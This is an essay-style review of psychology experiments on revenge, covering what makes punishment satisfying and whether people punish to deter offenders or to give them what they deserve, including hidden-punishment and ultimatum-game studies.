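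The twelve experiments used volunteers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Only some participants could share a resource with a third party, but every participant then responded to someone else's selfishness.

- In seven anonymous experiments with 8,440 people, participants reported more outrage when they had not been able to share.
- In four anonymous experiments with 6,076 people, participants who had not been able to share were also more willing to pay to punish.

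Alternatively, people who could have shared and didn't may have felt awkward about condemning selfishness in others. If so, the opportunity to share should not reduce outrage among people who take it. Jordan and Rand estimated how likely each participant was to share and found some evidence that the effect was not limited to the selfish ones. They also found that participants who could share were less concerned about their reputations, which statistically accounted for part of the drop in outrage. This second finding is weaker evidence, because they had planned to use one of their two measures of concern to sort participants into types. They treated that measure as a step between the opportunity to share and the drop in outrage only after finding that the opportunity had changed it.

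The most distinctive prediction is that people who tend not to deliberate should rely more on habit. Less deliberative people did respond more to the opportunity to share in the anonymous punishment experiments, but not in experiments with 3,422 people whose reputations really were at stake. This makes sense if careful thinkers consider reputation only when it matters. Deliberation also made no difference to outrage, which Jordan and Rand connect to expressing outrage being free in these experiments, so that careful thinkers had no reason to hold back.

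These large, cleverly designed experiments show that punishment in an anonymous game can vary with cues to reputation that are irrelevant there. They don't show that revenge works the same way, because the participants were bystanders and the reputation was for being trustworthy, not dangerous. A similar experiment on revenge could give some victims a chance to show that they are tough, for example by winning a contest of nerve against someone else, before a stranger wrongs them in private. If people carry over a habit of protecting a reputation for toughness, these victims should take less revenge than victims who had no such chance, whereas if revenge is purely retributive, the two groups should not differ.

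### What would refute the deterrence account

The deterrence account can explain why victims retaliate more when it would deter more. It can also explain, in several ways, why victims retaliate when it can't deter anyone. Their psychology may be out of date, or they may be hedging against uncertainty or acting from habit. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, by Akdeniz and van Veelen, adds another explanation. It argues that "rationally irrational" behaviour can evolve in games such as the ultimatum game, because a threat is more believable from someone who doesn't stop to calculate. On this view, a responder who refuses a low offer in a one-shot game is not making a mistake, provided that proposers can usually tell she is the kind of person who would refuse.

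Each of these explanations is reasonable, but together they could protect the deterrence account from almost any result. Fehr and Henrich wrote in 2003 that they knew of no version of the mismatch argument that made clear, refutable predictions. McCullough and colleagues accept in principle that a hypothesis about function is doubtful if the system lacks the features that the function requires. They still need to state in advance which cues people could ignore without contradicting the deterrence account.

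The mismatch hypothesis itself suggests where to draw the line. It can excuse people for ignoring a sentence on a screen that promises anonymity, because no ancestor ever read one. It can't excuse them for ignoring cues that were around for most of human history, such as a crowd of neighbours or an offender who has left for good. With this in mind, the following results would count heavily against the claim that vengeance is calibrated to deter:

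- **Victims ignore the odds of another meeting.** Suppose experimenters tell victims that the chance of meeting the offender again is 50 percent, 10 percent or zero, and make sure that he can neither hit back nor offer them anything. A mind that copes with uncertainty should retaliate less as the chance falls, though perhaps never stop.
- **Victims ignore old and obvious cues.** This would mean real victims, with something to lose, who take the same revenge whether the offender is staying next door or leaving the country, and whether or not the neighbours know. The students who imagined being cheated by a member of their investment club come uncomfortably close to this, although they were rating a story.
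- **Revenge increases as its deterrent value falls**, when retaliating is equally safe and equally cheap in every condition.
- **The size of the possible mistake makes no difference.** If people punish strangers because they are hedging, they should do it less when a relationship with the offender could never have amounted to much, or when punishing is expensive compared with any future harm it might prevent.

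None of these results would show that revenge has no deterrent function, since even anger that ignored every cue could make people afraid to start trouble. To refute the broader claim that revenge deters, researchers would have to show that, in communities where everyone knows how the others behave, people known for retaliating are wronged as often as comparable people who don't retaliate. Even a defender of the commitment explanation could not account for that finding, because committing to revenge is useful only if the threat deters someone.

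In other experiments, the offender suffers but never learns that anyone has punished him. These also challenge the deterrence account, because the punishment cannot teach him a lesson.

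## Experiments on what makes revenge satisfying

People usually feel satisfied when they get what they were after, so psychologists have tried to work out what avengers want by giving them revenge in different forms and measuring how they feel afterwards. Adam Smith had already proposed that revenge often aims mainly to bring the offender back to "a more just sense of what he owes us", and that it is always imperfect when it fails to do this (quoted in Jarrett, 2011, *What makes revenge sweet?*).

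### Suffering and understanding

The understanding hypothesis is a modern version of Smith's idea. It holds that revenge satisfies the victim when the offender realises that he is suffering because of what he did. The rival comparative suffering hypothesis, which In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?* traces to the psychologist Nico Frijda, holds that an offence leaves the victim feeling worse than the offender, and the victim wants to remove the difference. If so, the source of the offender's suffering shouldn't matter. If a scheming colleague's trousers split during a presentation, his victim should be as satisfied as if she had arranged it.

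The understanding hypothesis fits deterrence better than the comparative suffering hypothesis does. Comparative suffering fits envy and the kind of retribution that requires only that the offender suffer.

*What makes revenge sweet* (Gollwitzer and Denzler, 2009) tested both hypotheses in one experiment. After a provocation, the offender suffered either through the volunteer's revenge or through fate. He also either did or did not signal that he understood why he was suffering.

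Gollwitzer and Denzler used a lexical decision task instead of asking people how satisfied they were. In this task, people decide as fast as they can whether each string of letters is a real word, and they recognise a word faster when related ideas are already on their minds. Denzler and colleagues (2008) explain in *How goal fulfillment decreases aggression* that people keep ideas related to a task in mind until they finish it and then suppress them, which is also why they remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones. An avenger who has got what he wanted should therefore become slower to recognise aggressive words, relative to other words.

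In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance* reports that taking revenge made volunteers' aggressive thoughts less accessible only when the offender signalled that he understood. The drop is notable because acting aggressively usually makes such thoughts more accessible.

People can't easily adjust their answers on the task to look forgiving or tough. But the task measures whether aggression is still on someone's mind, and people can stop thinking about aggression for several reasons. A conciliatory message, for example, might calm an angry person who had never wanted the offender to understand anything. So researchers had to ask avengers whether they felt they had got justice.

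### What the offender writes back

*What gives victims satisfaction when they seek revenge?* (Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt, 2011) reports three experiments. In the first, 83 students each wrote a short essay and exchanged it with a fictitious partner for marking. Each student received an unfairly harsh mark that would affect their earnings. They then drew lots. A "lose" lot made the partner lose money by chance, and a "power" lot let the student decide whether to reduce the partner's payment. Some students later received a message in which the partner wondered whether this had happened because of having been so mean.

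Students whose partners lost money by chance were as satisfied as students who could take revenge, as the comparative suffering hypothesis predicts. But among the students who took revenge, those who received the message tended to be more satisfied than those who heard nothing.

In the second experiment, a lottery decided whether the unfair partner lost or gained course credit, so nobody could take revenge. Students were more satisfied when the partner lost credit than when he gained it, but only if he wrote to admit that he had got what he deserved.

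This supports the understanding hypothesis, but it is hard to explain by deterrence. A partner who regards his bad luck as deserved may have learned that he behaved badly, but he has learned nothing about what this victim will do if he behaves badly again. Students seem to have valued the admission itself. Deterrence could still explain this if an admission is usually a good sign that someone will behave better, and people respond to that sign regardless of what produced it. That is plausible, but the admission would then be a cue to future conduct of every kind, including conduct that has nothing to do with fear of the victim.

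The third experiment let students take revenge directly. Each student solved anagrams with a supposed partner, and every solution earned the pair a raffle ticket for a €25 gift certificate. Most students proposed an equal split of the tickets, but the partner claimed almost all of them. Students could then reduce the partner's share, and about 60 percent cut it as far as the rules allowed, which left the partner with far fewer tickets than an equal split would have, according to APS Observer's *The Complicated Psychology of Revenge* (2011).

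Most avengers who then wrote to the partner mentioned the unfairness. Some received a reply acknowledging that the partner had been punished for being selfish. Others received a reply that showed no such understanding and sounded a little indignant. Avengers were much more satisfied after the first kind of reply, and only that kind left them more satisfied than students who had taken no revenge.

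The comparison with students who took no revenge is weak because the students themselves decided whether to punish. Those who let the partner keep his tickets may have cared less from the start. The comparison between the two replies avoids this problem, but the indignant reply, besides showing no understanding, insults the victim again and signals that the offender may want to retaliate. Its unpleasantness could explain part of the difference. The first experiment helps address this concern because it compared an understanding message with silence, and the difference was in the same direction.

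Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer (2014), in *Get the Message*, distinguished understanding from repentance, because an offender can understand why someone punished him and still think he did nothing wrong. Across three studies, victims were most satisfied when the offender both acknowledged the victim's intent to punish him and showed that his attitude to wrongdoing had improved.

The revenge system that McCullough and colleagues describe does not require an offender to change morally, since revenge can make him more cautious without improving his character. The additional satisfaction victims get from moral change may mean that they want something other than deterrence, or that they want good treatment in future and prefer an offender who will provide it even when nobody is checking.

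Princeton University's *Victims want to change, not just punish, offenders* (2014) draws a stronger conclusion in its headline, but a victim's pleasure at receiving an apology doesn't show that she punished in order to get one. She may have punished in anger, expecting nothing.

### Punishers who felt worse

*The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, 2008) presents the best-known evidence that revenge disappoints. Students played a public goods game with three other players, whose moves came from a computer. One of the three urged everybody to cooperate and then kept her own money. On average, the students earned $2.51 and she earned $5.59. At the end, some students could fine her anonymously, paying 5 cents for every 15 cents they took from her. A second group never heard that fines were possible. A third group imagined that they could fine her and predicted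 how they would feel.

In the group that could punish, 14 of 15 students did, spending an average of 51 cents. Carlsmith and colleagues measured mood immediately afterwards and again ten minutes later, and combined the ratings into a scale from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning a better mood. A later experiment with 75 students repeated the comparison and added a group who saw another player fine the free rider $1.65.

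| Condition | Average mood, first experiment | Average mood, later experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could punish | 3.52 | 3.74 |
| Saw another player punish | not included | 4.33 |
| Never heard of punishment | 4.79 | 4.58 |
| Predicted mood after punishing | 4.53 | 4.43 |
| Predicted mood after seeing another player punish | not included | 4.39 |

Students who could punish felt worse than students who could not, by more than one standard deviation in both experiments. They also felt worse than the forecasters predicted. Seeing someone else punish the free rider didn't worsen students' moods, but it didn't improve them either, contrary to the comparative suffering hypothesis.

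Carlsmith and colleagues think that punishing keeps the offence in mind. Ten minutes after the first game, punishers were thinking about the free rider more than the others were (4.33 versus 2.67 on a 7-point scale). The evidence that these thoughts caused the bad mood is only suggestive, because the test narrowly missed significance and an analysis in which the mood caused the thoughts was equally good.

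People also seem to underestimate how quickly they would get over an offence they let pass. Another 98 students read a description of the game and imagined having played it. They predicted a mood of 2.36 before hearing about punishment, 4.33 if they punished the free rider, and 4.76 if someone else did. Real players who never heard of punishment reported moods of 4.79 and 4.58. The comparison is rough because the studies used different students, but it suggests that people underestimate their recovery by more than they overestimate the pleasure of revenge.

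Carlsmith and colleagues also report that every punisher in the first experiment thought they would have been less happy without the chance to punish. But the averages printed beside this claim (4.00 for actual mood and 5.02 for imagined mood) contradict it if higher still means happier. In the later experiment, punishers thought they would have felt only slightly worse without that chance, and the difference was not statistically significant.

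These experiments don't show that revenge in general is unpleasant. The students who could punish had to think about the free rider again, make a decision and spend their own money, while the comparison group did none of this. The punishment was also weak. After an average fine of $1.53, the free rider still had about $4, while the punishers had about $2. In the raffle experiment, by contrast, avengers could leave the partner with less than a fair share. The free rider also never replied, so the punishers had no sign that she connected the fine with her selfishness or would behave differently.

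The deterrence account can accommodate disappointment here, because the game was over, the fine was anonymous, and nobody would fear the punisher as a result. It less easily explains why 14 of 15 students paid to impose the fine. The satisfaction seems better calibrated to deterrence than the urge to punish is. It comes too late to affect the punishment that produced it, but in daily life people could learn from it which kinds of revenge are worth taking. Carlsmith and colleagues wonder why people haven't already learned this, since almost everyone has retaliated against somebody, such as a rude driver. One explanation may be that revenge sometimes gets a visible response, and people remember those occasions.

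Funk and colleagues' results support this explanation. Participants accurately predicted their own satisfaction when they were told whether the offender would acknowledge the punishment. Funk and colleagues conclude that punishment is neither satisfying nor dissatisfying in itself. Carlsmith's forecasters may have imagined a chastened free rider, although no one had told them to expect one.

### Brief pleasure and lasting regret

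Carlsmith and colleagues combined positive and negative feelings into one score, which can hide a mixture of the two. Someone who takes revenge can believe that justice has been done and still be in a bad mood. Eadeh, Peak and Lambert made this argument in *The bittersweet taste of revenge* (2017). They measured mood, direct emotional reactions and the language people used, and found that revenge can produce good and bad feelings at the same time.

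In a 2004 brain-imaging study, Swiss researchers found that the caudate nucleus, an area associated with reward, became active as people who had been cheated decided whether to punish. The finding became famous as proof that revenge is sweet, but Carlsmith and colleagues point out that the researchers recorded this activity during the minute before the decision, so it may reflect the same hopeful expectation that their own forecasters had.

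*Sweet Revenge Feels Less Bitter* reports two experiments that tested whether people feel pleasure immediately after taking revenge. Volunteers played a game in which one opponent kept choosing to blast them with noise and another showed no such preference. They then pressed a key to try to select one of the two for a noise blast, but on some trials the computer secretly made the choice for them, as The Psychologist describes. This let the researchers compare punishing the provoker with punishing the other player without relying on whom people preferred to punish. The researchers measured feelings indirectly through an affect misattribution procedure, which uses people's tendency to let a passing feeling influence their judgment of something unrelated.

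Only people who wanted revenge reacted more positively after punishing the provoker than after punishing the other player. But in the second experiment, which included trials where nobody was punished, volunteers reacted more positively to those trials than to punishing either opponent. So revenge made hurting someone feel less bad, but not better than hurting no one.

### When the offender shows pain

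In most of this research, the offender replied in writing or not at all, but in ordinary life people taking revenge can often see the offender's face. Eder, Mitschke and Gollwitzer (2020), in *What stops revenge taking?*, asked which facial expression makes people stop taking revenge. They ran four experiments with 191 people, after excluding 57 who had not punished aggressive opponents more than mild ones.

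Participants played a reaction-time game in rounds of five trials. The loser of each trial heard a blast of noise at one of five volumes, chosen by the other player. In the important rounds, the participant lost the first three trials to an opponent who chose loud blasts, then won the last two. After the first win, a supposedly live video showed the opponent reacting with pain, anger, sadness or calm. Eder and colleagues measured how much the participant changed the volume for the second win.

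Pain reduced the punishment most, by about 0.6 of a level in each experiment. Compared with a calm reaction, its average effect across the four experiments was a correlation of 0.39, which is fairly large. Anger had almost no effect (0.02), and sadness had at most a small one (0.16, not significant). Telling participants that an angry opponent had also found the noise painful made no difference, so they apparently had to see his suffering rather than just know about it.

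Eder and colleagues say their results don't fit the understanding hypothesis. They reason that an angry opponent rejects the punishment, so avengers who want to be understood should have punished him harder, but they didn't. This seems a weak test, because no opponent ever said that he had deserved the noise. The experiments show that one possible sign of misunderstanding doesn't provoke more revenge, but not whether a clear sign of understanding would have reduced revenge as much as pain did.

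People can stop retaliating without feeling satisfied. In the first experiment, participants' ratings of whether justice had been done did not vary with the opponent's expression. They may have turned the volume down because they felt guilty or sorry for him. Most participants were women and all the opponents were men, which may also have affected the results.

Mitschke's *Facing Enemies* reports that people reacted positively to an opponent's suffering when it matched the punishment they had chosen. She concludes that the offender's suffering is the proximate goal of revenge, which she distinguishes from any ultimate goals. A defender of deterrence can therefore accept the findings about pain and still hold that revenge ultimately serves to deter. An offender in obvious pain has noticed the consequences of what he did, so a victim who wants to deter him has less reason to punish him further.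 But a retributivist who thinks that offenders should suffer up to some limit would stop at the same point.

### Does revenge satisfy only when the offender understands?

In LMU Munich's *Punishment, Revenge and Forgiveness*, Gollwitzer's group concludes that revenge can satisfy a need for justice, but only if the perpetrator understands why the victim took it. The third experiment of 2011 and the word-recognition experiment support that condition. The first experiment of 2011 does not, because a chance loss satisfied victims as much as the opportunity for revenge did.

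The most direct challenge comes from *A Painful Message* (2022), a preregistered experiment co-authored by Gollwitzer, in which 514 American adults read summaries of criminal cases. The summaries varied in whether the offender had suffered from his punishment and whether he understood that his crime was wrong. Either suffering or understanding was enough to make people more satisfied with the sentence and less inclined to punish further. The two together had no more effect than either one alone, which the researchers had not expected. The pattern was the same for theft and aggravated robbery, and whether people imagined being the victim or an outsider.

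If understanding were necessary, suffering without it should have had no effect. Perhaps people treat the two as substitutes because each is a sign that the punishment has worked. Participants may also have assumed that a criminal who suffered must have understood why, or that one who understood must have felt bad. The experiment also concerned a court's sentence rather than the participants' own revenge, and imagining a robbery doesn't make people angry in the way that being robbed does.

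The evidence indicates that revenge is more satisfying when the offender understands why it was taken, and in some laboratory settings revenge without that understanding brings no measurable benefit. In other settings, though, the offender's suffering can be satisfying by itself, and nobody has shown that people who take revenge outside the laboratory are unsatisfied when the offender never understands.

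### How much harm people will give up to explain themselves

People give up nothing when they rate their satisfaction, so the ratings show little about how much they want to be understood. Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2019) made people choose instead, in *It's Not About the Money. It's About Sending a Message!* In their preregistered online experiment, each of 903 pairs had to adjust 50 sliders on a screen for $1.50 per person. One member divided the work unfairly, taking only 5 or 10 sliders and leaving the rest to the other.

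Both partners were then due a surprise bonus of $1. Before the unfair partner heard about his bonus, the other partner could privately leave it alone or cut it by 50 or 90 cents. Only the 50-cent cut came with a message, and what it revealed differed between four groups of about 200 people.

| What the message revealed | No cut | 50-cent cut with message | 90-cent cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about a loss | 37% | 20% | 43% |
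| The loss | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| The loss and the reason | 33% | 41% | 25% |
| The loss, the reason and who had caused it | 32% | 34% | 34% |

In every group, between 63 and 69 percent of people punished their partner, so the chance to explain did not make many more people punish, but it did make them punish less harshly. When a smaller cut came with a message giving the reason, many chose it over a larger cut that the partner would never have recognised as punishment. This raised the share choosing the smaller cut from 26 to 41 percent, an increase well beyond chance. Telling the partner only that he had lost money added just 6 points, which could easily be chance.

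The last row matters most for deterrence. A victim who wants an offender to leave her alone needs him to know who retaliated. Yet revealing this made the message, if anything, less popular. The overall fall from 41 to 34 percent could be chance, but among women the share fell from 48 to 28 percent, while among men it rose slightly from 35 to 40. Molnar and colleagues suggest that some people want to stand up for themselves and others fear retaliation or don't want to look petty. In a single encounter online, telling the offender who punished him or why had no deterrent value for the punisher, yet many people gave up 40 cents' worth of harm to tell him why.

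### Deterrence, respect or blame

McCullough takes the importance of acknowledgment as support for his view that "revenge wants deterrence" (*What Does Revenge Want?*, 2015). But at least two other accounts also predict that victims will want the offender to understand.

One explanation for why revenge satisfies is that victims want respect. An offender treats the victim as someone whose interests hardly count, and takes back that insult by acknowledging the punishment. *When transgressors intend to cause harm* (Strelan, Van Prooijen and Gollwitzer, 2020) starts from the idea that victims usually want to restore the personal power that the offence threatened. Gollwitzer's group sums up the message of revenge as "You can't treat me that way", which could equally be a demand for respect or a warning.

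The other draws on philosophical theories of punishment in which deserved punishment conveys blame. If the offender doesn't recognise the blame, it hasn't been conveyed to him, even if he has suffered enough. On this view, a retributivist should care about acknowledgment for its own sake, and even more about repentance.

In *Revenge enables reconciliation*, Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues describe research from 2022 that compared respect with moral change in the offender. Participants first recalled taking revenge on someone who had treated them unfairly. Those who had felt stronger and more respected afterwards, or who saw a moral change in the offender, were more satisfied. Only perceived moral change was associated with willingness to reconcile. In further studies, participants imagined taking revenge and then read the offender's response. The responses varied in whether he said that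 he respected them and thought them competent, and in whether he said that he knew he had done wrong and wouldn't do it again. Both messages increased satisfaction and willingness to reconcile, and the second had the stronger effect.

So respect matters, but it is probably not all that victims want. The second message contained both an admission of wrongdoing, whose appeal fits blame theories, and a promise not to repeat it, whose appeal fits deterrence, so we can't use the comparison to tell which explanation is right.

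Sending a message is also hard to separate from deterring, because people expect messages to deter. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* shows that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. Offenders also read motives into punishment. According to CORDIS's *Towards a more inclusive and effective paradigm for achieving criminal justice*, those who believe the punisher cares about the relationship become more willing to change, while those who see spite or self-interest become hostile and less willing. An offender may therefore understand why a victim hurt him and be no easier to deter.

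To separate the three readings, an experiment would have to test the parts of the offender's reply separately. After the victim took revenge, one offender could admit that he deserved it but add that he would probably do the same again. Another could deny doing anything wrong but say that he would never risk it with this victim again. A third could express respect for the victim without mentioning the wrong or the future. The replies would need to be equally polite, and the researchers would also vary whether the offender would have another chance to harm the victim.

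If victims want deterrence, the promise without the admission should satisfy them more than the admission without the promise, and the difference should be larger when the offender will have another opportunity. If they want him to accept blame, the admission should satisfy them more, whether or not he will have another opportunity. If they want respect, the third reply should satisfy them even though it contains neither the promise nor the admission. The third reply is needed to distinguish a desire for respect from a desire for deterrence, because the promise also shows some respect for the victim's power to retaliate.

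A result against the deterrence account would be hard to explain with the mismatch hypothesis, because any ancestor could have understood an offender who openly intended to do it again. To check the satisfaction ratings, the researchers could then let each victim pay for further punishment. If a victim said she was satisfied but kept paying to hurt the offender, she would still want something that his reply had not given her.

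## Experiments and surveys that test the motive to punish

How people feel after taking revenge may be a poor guide to why they took it. To study the motive itself, psychologists have varied the facts of a crime and recorded which changes affect the sentence people choose. Other experiments let people pay to punish an offender who can never find out about the punishment.

### Which facts change a sentence

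The penalty needed to deter a crime can differ from the penalty the criminal deserves. Suppose a thief can steal $100, and the police catch half of all thieves. A fine deters him only if it is more than $200, because he expects to pay it half the time. If the police catch one thief in ten, the fine has to be more than $1,000. Someone who cares only about what the thief deserves would set the same fine in both cases, since the theft is equally wrong.

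Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson used contrasts of this kind in *Why do we punish?* (2002), which asked participants to read about crimes and choose sentences. Participants gave harsher sentences for more serious offences but hardly adjusted them for facts that matter for deterrence, such as how likely offenders are to be caught. They said they strongly favoured deterrence as a reason to punish, but kept sentencing according to what they thought the offender deserved.

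In *The roles of retribution and utility in determining punishment* (2006), Carlsmith studied what information people seek before choosing a punishment. People preferred information relevant to how much punishment the offender deserved over information about deterring others or keeping him from offending again. Learning what he deserved also made them more confident in the punishment they chose.

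People therefore talk about deterrence more than they act on it. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) cites older surveys in which people often justified punishment by its power to prevent crime. If the punishments people choose don't follow that reason, their stating it is weak evidence that it motivates them. They may give it because it sounds more respectable than wanting someone to suffer.

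These participants were judging crimes against strangers, at no expense to themselves, so their sentences may reveal little about vengeance. Sentencing by seriousness may also be compatible with deterrence. Petersen and colleagues argue that the less weight an offender gives his victims' welfare, the harsher the punishment needed to raise that weight to an acceptable level. This explanation is incomplete because the penalty that makes an offence unprofitable depends on what the offender gained. Two vandals who each get $50 worth of enjoyment need the same penalty to deter them, even if one did $100 of damage and the other $5,000. A defender of the explanation could reply that a victim who stands to lose $5,000 should want a larger margin of safety.

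A 2007 survey by Petersen suggests that people look ahead when deciding whether to punish a criminal. It asked about three cases, involving rape, vandalism and assault. Respondents' expectations of the criminal's future behavior predicted whether they wanted to punish or rehabilitate him. The seriousness of the crime didn't predict that choice, but it did predict how long a sentence they wanted. If people first decide whether to punish and then how much, experiments that ask only for a sentence could miss the forward-looking part of the decision.

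The survey doesn't show that respondents who expected more crimes wanted to deter them. They may have wanted the criminal locked up where he could do no harm, or thought him a worse person who deserved less sympathy. Petersen and colleagues also found that supporters of rehabilitation were less sure of their answer, and the more consistently they supported it, the less sure they were. They had predicted this, because making peace with an offender exposes people to him again.

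### Punishment that the offender never discovers

Punishment usually both hurts the offender and tells him that he did wrong. If people punish an offender who will learn of it, they may want him to suffer, or they may want to send him a message. In *Folk retributivism and the communication confound*, Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2013) call this overlap the communication confound and report that people were still inclined to punish when the offender would not learn of the punishment.

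Anonymous one-shot games do not separate retribution from deterrence. Crockett and colleagues point out that a player who loses money for being selfish may treat other people better after leaving the laboratory, and the punisher may hope for that. Brain imaging does not separate the two motives either, because the reward areas that become active when people punish also respond to benefits that people expect much later. To isolate retribution, the experimenters had to keep the offender from finding out about the punishment.

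Their game had three players: a punisher, a bystander and a trustee. The punisher and the bystander each started with 5 Swiss francs, which they could entrust to the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the entrusted money by a whole number from 2 to 6. The trustee then gave one of them nothing, a quarter or a half of the multiplied sum, while a computer decided what the other got back. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any of it to reduce the trustee's earnings by 2 francs for every franc spent.

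The punisher was a victim if the trustee had decided how much to return to the punisher, and a third party if the trustee had decided how much to return to the bystander. Earlier studies had usually compared victims in two-player games with third parties in three-player games, so the third parties had an extra person watching. This experiment used the same number of players in both cases.

In the open version, the trustee learned from a letter that came with his payment whether the punisher had punished him and by how much. In the hidden version he was told nothing, and he couldn't work it out from his payment because he didn't know how much the other players' transfers had brought him in total or how much the computer had given back.

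Some of the hidden punishment could still come from envy or spite. To measure that part, the experimenters included games where a computer made all the trustee's decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a victim spends 1.50 francs on punishing a selfish trustee openly, 1.00 in secret, and 0.30 in secret when the computer was responsible. The 0.30 has nothing to do with blame, since the trustee chose nothing in that game. The other 0.70 of the secret spending measures retribution, and the extra 0.50 spent openly measures the wish to let the trustee know he was punished.

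The punishers were 111 men with an average age of 23. They passed a quiz on the difference between the two versions, then played 54 games, each against different people. They punished selfish trustees more often and more heavily than fair ones in every condition. The table gives this effect in standard deviations, which reflect how reliably selfishness raised punishment and don't convert directly into francs.

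| Punisher | Would the trustee learn of it? | Effect of selfishness on how often people punished | Effect on how much they spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victim | Yes | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| Victim | No | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Third party | Yes | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Third party | No | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The last figure narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), so the evidence that third parties spend more on punishing selfishness in secret is weaker than the rest. Victims punishing in secret also punished a trustee more when he had chosen to be selfish than when the computer had chosen for him (an effect of about 0.6), so envy and spite can't explain all of the secret punishment.

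If punishment is hidden, the offender has no chance of understanding it, so under the inequality from the section on models, punishing him has no deterrent value. People who punished only to deter would stop. These men punished less but didn't stop, so they were partly sensitive to whether the offender would find out. A few also punished trustees who had fairly returned half, and they spent no more on it when the trustee would know. The wish to inform the target therefore seems specific to punishing wrongs, rather than part of hurting people in general.

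The trustee would never meet the punisher again, so any deterrence behind the difference between open and hidden punishment could benefit only other people. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak's account of revenge is about deterrence that benefits the avenger. The difference may also have nothing to do with deterrence. Crockett and colleagues acknowledge that punishers may have wanted the trustee to feel bad as well as lose money. In other experiments, people dividing money gave more when they expected a written message from the recipient, which suggests that disapproval hurts. If punishers did want the trustee to feel bad, part of the open punishment was also retributive.

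The comparison between victims and third parties fits poorly with the deterrence account. Victims spent more than third parties on secretly punishing deliberate selfishness, but the extra punishment that people imposed when the trustee would find out was not significantly larger for victims. Being wronged seems to strengthen the motive to punish in secret, which can't deter anyone. If revenge serves to protect the victim, being wronged should also increase people's desire for the offender to know about the punishment.

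The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of what people will give up for retribution. Each man saw both versions many times, which made the contrast between them obvious. The experimenters paid out only one of the 54 games, chosen at random, so a franc spent in any one game reduced a punisher's expected earnings by less than 0.02 francs. "Hidden" punishment was hidden only from the offender. The experimenters recorded every choice, and Kurzban and colleagues' study of audiences showed that being observed by an experimenter can make people punish more.

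After the games, the men rated their own motives on a 5-point scale. They gave deterrence an average of 3.06 and retribution only 1.75. Men who rated deterrence higher increased their spending more when the trustee would find out (a correlation of 0.42). Ratings of retribution did not correlate with retributive punishment (0.02). The reported p-values suggest that these correlations come from fewer than 50 of the 111 men, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. Even so, the men who punished in secret were evidently bad at recognising their retributive motive, or reluctant to admit it.

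*The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi and colleagues, 2009) describes a version of the ultimatum game in which a responder who refuses an unfair offer loses her own share but leaves the proposer's share untouched. Between 30 and 40 percent of responders refused, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the ordinary game. About as many refused when the proposer would never learn of it. A refusal the proposer never learns of, and that takes nothing from him, can't punish him or teach him anything. So people sometimes give up money after unfair treatment for reasons other than retribution or deterrence, perhaps because taking the money would feel like accepting the insult. Some refusals in the ordinary game probably have the same motive, so they can't all be counted as revenge.

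The mixture of motives appears early in life. In *Children punish third parties to satisfy both consequentialist and retributive motives* (2021), Marshall, Yudkin and Crockett let young children punish a wrongdoer if they gave something up themselves. The children punished even when punishment would only make the wrongdoer worse off, and considerably more when it would also teach him a lesson. This makes it less likely that adults acquire the retributive motive from years of contact with courts and moral theories. But children of that age have already seen a lot of punishment, so the result doesn't show that the motive is innate.

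### From a retributive motive to a deterrent function

People punish even when the offender will never know about it, which shows that they have a motive besides deterring the offender. That motive could still have evolved because it deters, since a threat can be more believable when it comes from someone who wants offenders to get what they deserve. The same argument can explain why people ignore detection rates when they choose sentences.

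However, the argument only shows that retributive motives are compatible with a deterrent function. Suppose these motives would be 90 percent likely if revenge evolved to deter, and also 90 percent likely if it evolved for some other reason. Finding them would then not change the odds between the two explanations. Evidence for a deterrent function has to come from features of the motive that we would expect if revenge evolved to deter, but not otherwise.

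Petersen and colleagues describe one such feature. They argue that the punitive feeling has two goals, to make the offender suffer and to make him connect his suffering with what he did. Hidden punishment achieves only the first, so the men's weaker desire for it supports this account. That some desire remained suggests that the first goal can operate without the second. The mismatch hypothesis could partly explain why the men still punished in secret, because they learned from written instructions that the trustee wouldn't find out. But they clearly understood the instructions, since they punished less when the punishment was hidden.

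McCullough and colleagues, in their reply to commentators, list further features that a well-designed system should have. Someone deciding whether to forgive or take revenge should:

- pay more for information about the offender's value as a partner, and about the risk that he will offend again, than for other facts about him;
- attend to this information readily and remember it despite distractions;
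- check whether the offender is faking it;
- recall past events that are a fair guide to his value and the risk he poses;
- give more weight to how he has treated them than to how he has treated other people.

The last prediction agrees with Krasnow and colleagues' finding that people base their punishment mainly on how someone has treated them. The first is hard to reconcile with Carlsmith's finding that people look for information about what an offender deserves, although his participants had not been wronged and had no relationship with the offender to lose. A fairer test would let victims buy either details of the offence or information about whether the offender will have another chance to harm them.

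McCullough and colleagues cite research finding that stronger men are more prone to anger and see aggression as more effective. Women report being nearly a standard deviation less vengeful than men, but are no less prone to anger. These differences make sense if people adjust revenge to the risk of retaliation. They are weaker evidence about deterrence, because an avenger who wanted only to give offenders what they deserve would also want to avoid retaliation. A strong man may also have learned from winning arguments that anger works for him.

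### A simpler origin

In *Payback without Bookkeeping*, the philosopher Wiegman thinks that the motive to retaliate is older and simpler than the deterrence account implies. He compares it to the way paper wasps build elaborate nests by following simple rules, without a plan of the finished nest.

Wiegman challenges the idea that revenge depends on tracking how much weight other people give one's welfare. Such tracking requires an animal to distinguish deliberate harm from accidents, an ability researchers have found in only a handful of species besides humans, most of them primates. If revenge depends on that ability, Wiegman reasons, it is probably no older than the primates.

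But rats already do something similar. A male rat that holds a territory attacks unfamiliar males, trying to bite their backs, and the intruder tries to escape or protects his back. If the intruder can't get out of the cage, the attacks can continue for almost an hour, long after he has gone on the defensive. Rats that lose a fight this way tend to give in quickly in later fights, even against evenly matched opponents. Further attacks therefore use up energy on a rival that is already deterred. Rats with no experience of fighting behave the same way, so they can't have learned that attacking brings rewards.

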